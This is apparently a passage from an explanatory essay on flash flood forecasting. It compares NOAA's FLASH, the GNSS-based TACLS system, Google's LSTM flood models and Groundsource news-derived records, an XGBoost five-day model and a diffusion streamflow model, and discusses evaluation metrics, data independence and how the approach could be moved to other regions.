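One of the main outputs is unit streamflow, the flow divided by the area that drains to that point. A flow of 100 cubic meters per second is unremarkable in a river that drains 5,000 square kilometers, where the unit streamflow is 0.02. In a canyon that drains 10 square kilometers, the same flow gives a value of 10 and would be catastrophic. WeatherNation's *Researchers Improve Warning Products for High Impact Flash Flood Events* describes how these values showed the threat escalating during the Tennessee flood of 21 August 2021, and then showed the water moving into local rivers after the rain ended.

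FLASH had a critical success index of 0.38 for floods above action stage, the water level at which officials start to prepare for flooding. Gourley and colleagues report that its estimates of when the flow would peak were off by less than two hours. An error close to two hours would be too large for the fastest streams near Los Angeles. According to CIWRO's *FLASH* (2025), the system performed twice as well as the older guidance before the Weather Service adopted it in 2016. The indexes of 0.38 and 0.20 are consistent with this, though the two evaluations may not have used the same floods.

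FLASH needs rain, while TACLS may detect moist air before the rain starts. But TACLS has no information on whether the ground will absorb the water or which creek will rise. A forecaster could use a red area on the TACLS map to decide where to look, then check flash flood guidance to see how much rain would cause flooding there.

TACLS's head start may shrink, however, because CIWRO's researchers are working to feed short-term rainfall forecasts into FLASH so that it can calculate floods from rain that has not yet fallen. If those forecasts are good, TACLS will have to improve on them, which is harder than being earlier than radar.

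### Google's flash flood models

Google began with the countries that have the fewest flood warning tools. In *Reproducing flash flood warnings with Machine Learning*, Zlydenko, Cohen and colleagues (2024) described a model that made daily forecasts from global weather data and maps of basin features, and evaluated it against US flash flood warnings. They did not expect it to outdo a professional hydrologist, but hoped it would provide reasonable warnings in regions that had none.

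*Closing the Gap in Pluvial Flash Flood Prediction* (Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues, 2025) describes a recurrent neural network, the family that includes LSTMs, trained to predict floods rather than warnings. It learned from NOAA's Storm Events Database, the official US record of severe weather reports, and used recent weather and hourly forecasts to estimate the probability of a flash flood in the next 24 hours. The network was about as accurate as the Weather Service's warnings, and the paper reports promising results outside the United States. A network trained on reports can learn from floods that forecasters missed, while TACLS still learns from warnings, which are an imperfect record of where floods occurred.

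Google needed flood records from the whole world for the model it released in March 2026, so its researchers used Gemini, the company's large language model, to extract 2.6 million past floods from news reports in more than 150 countries. *Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) reports that 60% of the extracted floods in a manual check had the right place and time. Another 22% were close enough to be useful, for example because the date was off by no more than a day. A one-day error may be tolerable for a forecast that covers 24 hours, but it would be far too large for training a system like TACLS, where half an hour can determine whether an alert is useful.

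The model is an LSTM, like the one in TACLS, but its inputs are very different. *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting* (Zlydenko and Cohen, 2026) lists satellite and other global rainfall data, weather forecasts from ECMWF and Google DeepMind, and local features such as terrain, urban density and how well the soil absorbs water. The forecasts appear on Google's public Flood Hub map. Each covers a square 20 km on a side, which is too large to single out a canyon. The model leaves out areas with fewer than about 100 people per square kilometer because news reports from them are sparse. *Ask a Scientist* (Hunt, 2026) reports that its flash flood forecasts were still limited to urban areas in August 2026. Much of the desert and mountain terrain that worries Southern California forecasters is therefore outside its coverage.

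Zlydenko and Cohen also scored the Weather Service's warnings, after converting them to the same 20 km squares and 24-hour periods. The warnings had a recall, or detection rate, of 22% and a precision of 44%. Precision is the share of alerts that match a recorded flood, so the false alarm ratio was 56%.

The 93% for TACLS measures how well it matched warnings rather than floods, so it is not comparable with these numbers. Software that copied every warning exactly would score 100% in the TACLS test and 22% in Google's.

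The 22% is also a rough estimate, because it covers only floods in an international database of high-impact disasters. The 44% is probably too low, because some floods that followed warnings never made the news. Each period lasts a whole day, so the test does not measure how long before a flood the warning came.

### Forecasts for the coming days

*Outrunning flash floods* (Pillosu, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict flash floods up to five days ahead, the longest range of the systems compared here. It uses XGBoost, a method that builds small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The model has 343 trees, none more than four decisions deep. Its inputs for each 31 km square are soil wetness, terrain ruggedness, vegetation density, and the probability, both there and in neighboring squares, of rain heavy enough to occur only once a year or once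 in 50 years.

The researchers trained the model on US flood reports from 2001 to 2020 and tested it on 2021 to 2024. Their main score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen flood case above a randomly chosen non-flood case. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.803 for the first day, 0.765 for the third and 0.746 for the fifth, which is a slow decline for such a local hazard.

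Its probabilities were reliable only up to about 10% on the first day and 2% on the fifth. Above those levels, floods occurred less often than the model predicted. A 2% chance five days ahead may be enough for a city to clear its storm drains or rearrange shifts, though not to evacuate a valley. TACLS's alerts would come too late for these early preparations.

Making missed floods count more in training raised the share of floods detected from about 40% to 90%, but it also raised the false alarm rate about twentyfold, to over 50%. The researchers kept the version with fewer false alarms.

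They also found that the model rated flat, densely vegetated land as more dangerous, the reverse of what hydrologists expect. This is probably because more people live in the lowlands and report floods there, and because vegetation is thickest in the summer storm season. Warnings may contain a milder form of the same bias, since forecasters have more reason to issue a warning for a populated valley than an empty one.

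### Predicting streamflow with diffusion

The Penn State model predicts a river's flow hour by hour. A flash flood can rise and recede within a few hours, so its peak largely disappears in a daily average. *Diffusion-Based Probabilistic Modeling for Hourly Streamflow Prediction and Assimilation* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) adapts diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. The model starts with 72 hours of random numbers and removes the noise in 50 steps to leave a plausible streamflow record. Weather data, river basin features and a daily simulation from a conventional hydrologic model guide each step. Different random numbers produce a somewhat different result, so repeated runs show how uncertain the prediction is.

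The researchers trained it on data from 516 US river basins from 1990 to 2003 and tested it on later years. They scored it with the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE):

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) / (sum of squared errors if one always predicts the average flow)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average flow scores 0. The diffusion model's median score was 0.774, compared with 0.763 and 0.756 for two leading LSTMs. When the researchers added gauge readings from the five hours before the forecast period, the score rose to 0.827. That gain was almost five times the gain from switching from the better LSTM to diffusion. This suggests that new observations can improve forecasts more than a better network can, which is encouraging for TACLS. However, a stream gauge measures the flood much more directly than a GNSS station does.

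The test was easier than live forecasting because the model received the weather, including the rain, for the hours it was predicting. A forecaster would have to supply predicted rain, and errors in that prediction would carry over into the streamflow predictions. Chaopeng Shen, the paper's corresponding author, was cautious about ranking such models. When Penn State announced the work in October 2026, he said, "There isn't one approach that stands out as the best" (Tkacik, 2026, *The techniques AI uses to create images can help predict floods*).

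### When GNSS moisture is independent evidence

SOPAC presents GNSS as "independent observational evidence" alongside radar, satellites and weather models. Two sources are independent in this sense if their errors are unrelated, so that one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. The benefit is easiest to calculate for two estimates of the same quantity. If each has a typical error of σ, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the typical error of their average is:

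σ · √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Suppose a weather model and a GNSS station both estimate precipitable water with a typical error of 4 mm. Averaging the two estimates reduces the typical error to 2.8 mm if their errors are uncorrelated, but only to 3.8 mm if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

GNSS and radar errors have different causes, so there is little reason for both systems to fail at the same moment. Radar errors come mostly from blocked beams and from converting echoes into rainfall estimates, while GNSS errors come from satellite orbits, receiver faults and assumptions about temperature. Both can still miss the same hazard, since neither moisture readings nor radar echoes reveal a clogged culvert.

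The case is weaker for weather models because some already use GNSS moisture data through data assimilation, which adjusts a model's starting conditions to fit the latest observations. *Operational Assimilation of GPS-IPW Observations* reports that developers had been feeding GPS moisture data into test versions of the Rapid Update Cycle, a short-range US weather model, since 1997. In Europe, a shared program turns data from stations built for precise positioning into moisture information for weather models, according to EUMETNET's *GNSS Water Vapour Observations*.

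TACLS and a weather model may agree because they use the same data. For example, if a station near the Salton Sea reports a surge of moisture, the weather model may predict heavy rain and TACLS may turn the map red. A forecaster who sees both may be overconfident, because much of the agreement comes from a single receiver. If that receiver is faulty, both predictions may be wrong.

The overlap is only partial. A weather model blends the GNSS reading with data from balloons, aircraft and satellites, any of which may outweigh it. TACLS also receives new readings every five minutes, so it may detect a change before the model's next run. Its advantage would then be speed rather than independence, and the developers could measure how much sooner it detects changes.

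### Measuring what GNSS adds

The direct way to find out what GNSS data contributes is to predict the same events with and without it. Both versions should have all the other data a forecaster would have at the time, such as radar rainfall, gauge readings, flash flood guidance and weather forecasts. The researchers would train both versions identically and set them to give the same number of false alarms over several full years. Any difference in which floods they detected or how early they gave alerts would then be due to the GNSS data. Trentini and colleagues used this approach when they added wet delay to the Aurora weather model, but they predicted six-hour rainfall on a coarse grid, not flash floods.

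If the weather forecasts TACLS uses already include GNSS moisture data, removing the station data from TACLS alone won't show how the system performs without it. The team could also rerun the weather model without the stations, which would take a lot of resources but show the value of the whole network. Or it could leave the weather model unchanged and measure what TACLS adds to it. The second test is more relevant to a forecaster deciding whether to open another map.

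Using the same events also shows researchers which floods each version detects. Suppose that, among 80 floods, the version with GNSS data detects nine that the other misses and misses three that the other detects, for a net gain of six. If GNSS made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in seven, so researchers would need to test more floods to tell whether GNSS helps. They should also train each version several times, since results vary between training runs.

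### Moving TACLS to other regions

NASA and SOPAC hope that others will adapt the approach. Southern California had an unusual advantage because it already had a dense network of stations, built because of the earthquake threat. In the Rapid Update Cycle tests, GPS moisture data improved humidity forecasts more as the number of US stations rose from fewer than 20 to almost 300. With one station every 150 km, forecasters could still track an atmospheric river but would miss many summer thunderstorms.

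Local climate is a second obstacle. San Diego forecasters associate 35 mm of precipitable water with heavy monsoon rain, but that amount is ordinary on a Gulf Coast summer day. A model trained in California might classify most summer days in Houston as dangerous. Measuring moisture relative to each station's normal level would only partly solve this, because the amount of extra moisture that leads to a flood also differs between climates.

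Pillosu and colleagues tested how well a flash flood model trained on only part of the United States works across the whole country. A model trained only in the east performed nearly as well as one trained on all the reports. A model trained only in the west did much worse, probably because the west has fewer reported floods and offered too few examples of the conditions elsewhere. TACLS, which was trained on one corner of the west, looks more like the western model. Its inputs are different, so the result may not apply exactly, but I wouldn't assume that the trained model can simply be used with another region's stations.

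In the same study, when the researchers kept only the western flood reports but still trained on the whole country, the model treated every eastern storm as harmless, and its score fell from about 0.80 to 0.57. A team extending TACLS would risk the same failure if it added stations from a region without warning records and labeled all their readings "no warning". It would be better to leave those stations out of the training.

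A model can work outside the region it was trained on if that region is varied enough. Pillosu and colleagues applied their model to the floods of October 2024 around Valencia, Spain, which killed 232 people. The city received comparatively little rain, but the model used the rain in neighboring grid squares to give it a flood probability of 5 to 10%, and forecasts made five days ahead already showed an elevated risk. Because this is a single, famous flood, it doesn't show how often such transfer succeeds.

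Third, the system needs a record to learn from. A team in Arizona or Texas could train on local flash flood warnings, as the Scripps team did. Records of the floods themselves are harder to find, even in those states. NOAA's researchers expected to download a single database of flash floods but had to assemble one from stream gauges, trained spotters and other sources, according to NSSL's *FLASH*.

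Many other countries have neither kind of record. Pillosu and colleagues note that the World Meteorological Organization's flash flood guidance program reaches only about 40% of the world's population. Places without weather radar might gain the most from GNSS moisture data, since they have little other data, but they also tend to lack the past warnings that TACLS needs for training. Google's news-based records could fill part of that gap for cities, if researchers can determine the flood times more precisely.

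Arizona would be a sensible first step because it shares the summer monsoon with Southern California and its forecasters issue the same kind of warning. The team could test the existing model on past Arizona storms, train a second model on local data, and compare the two before anyone relied on either.
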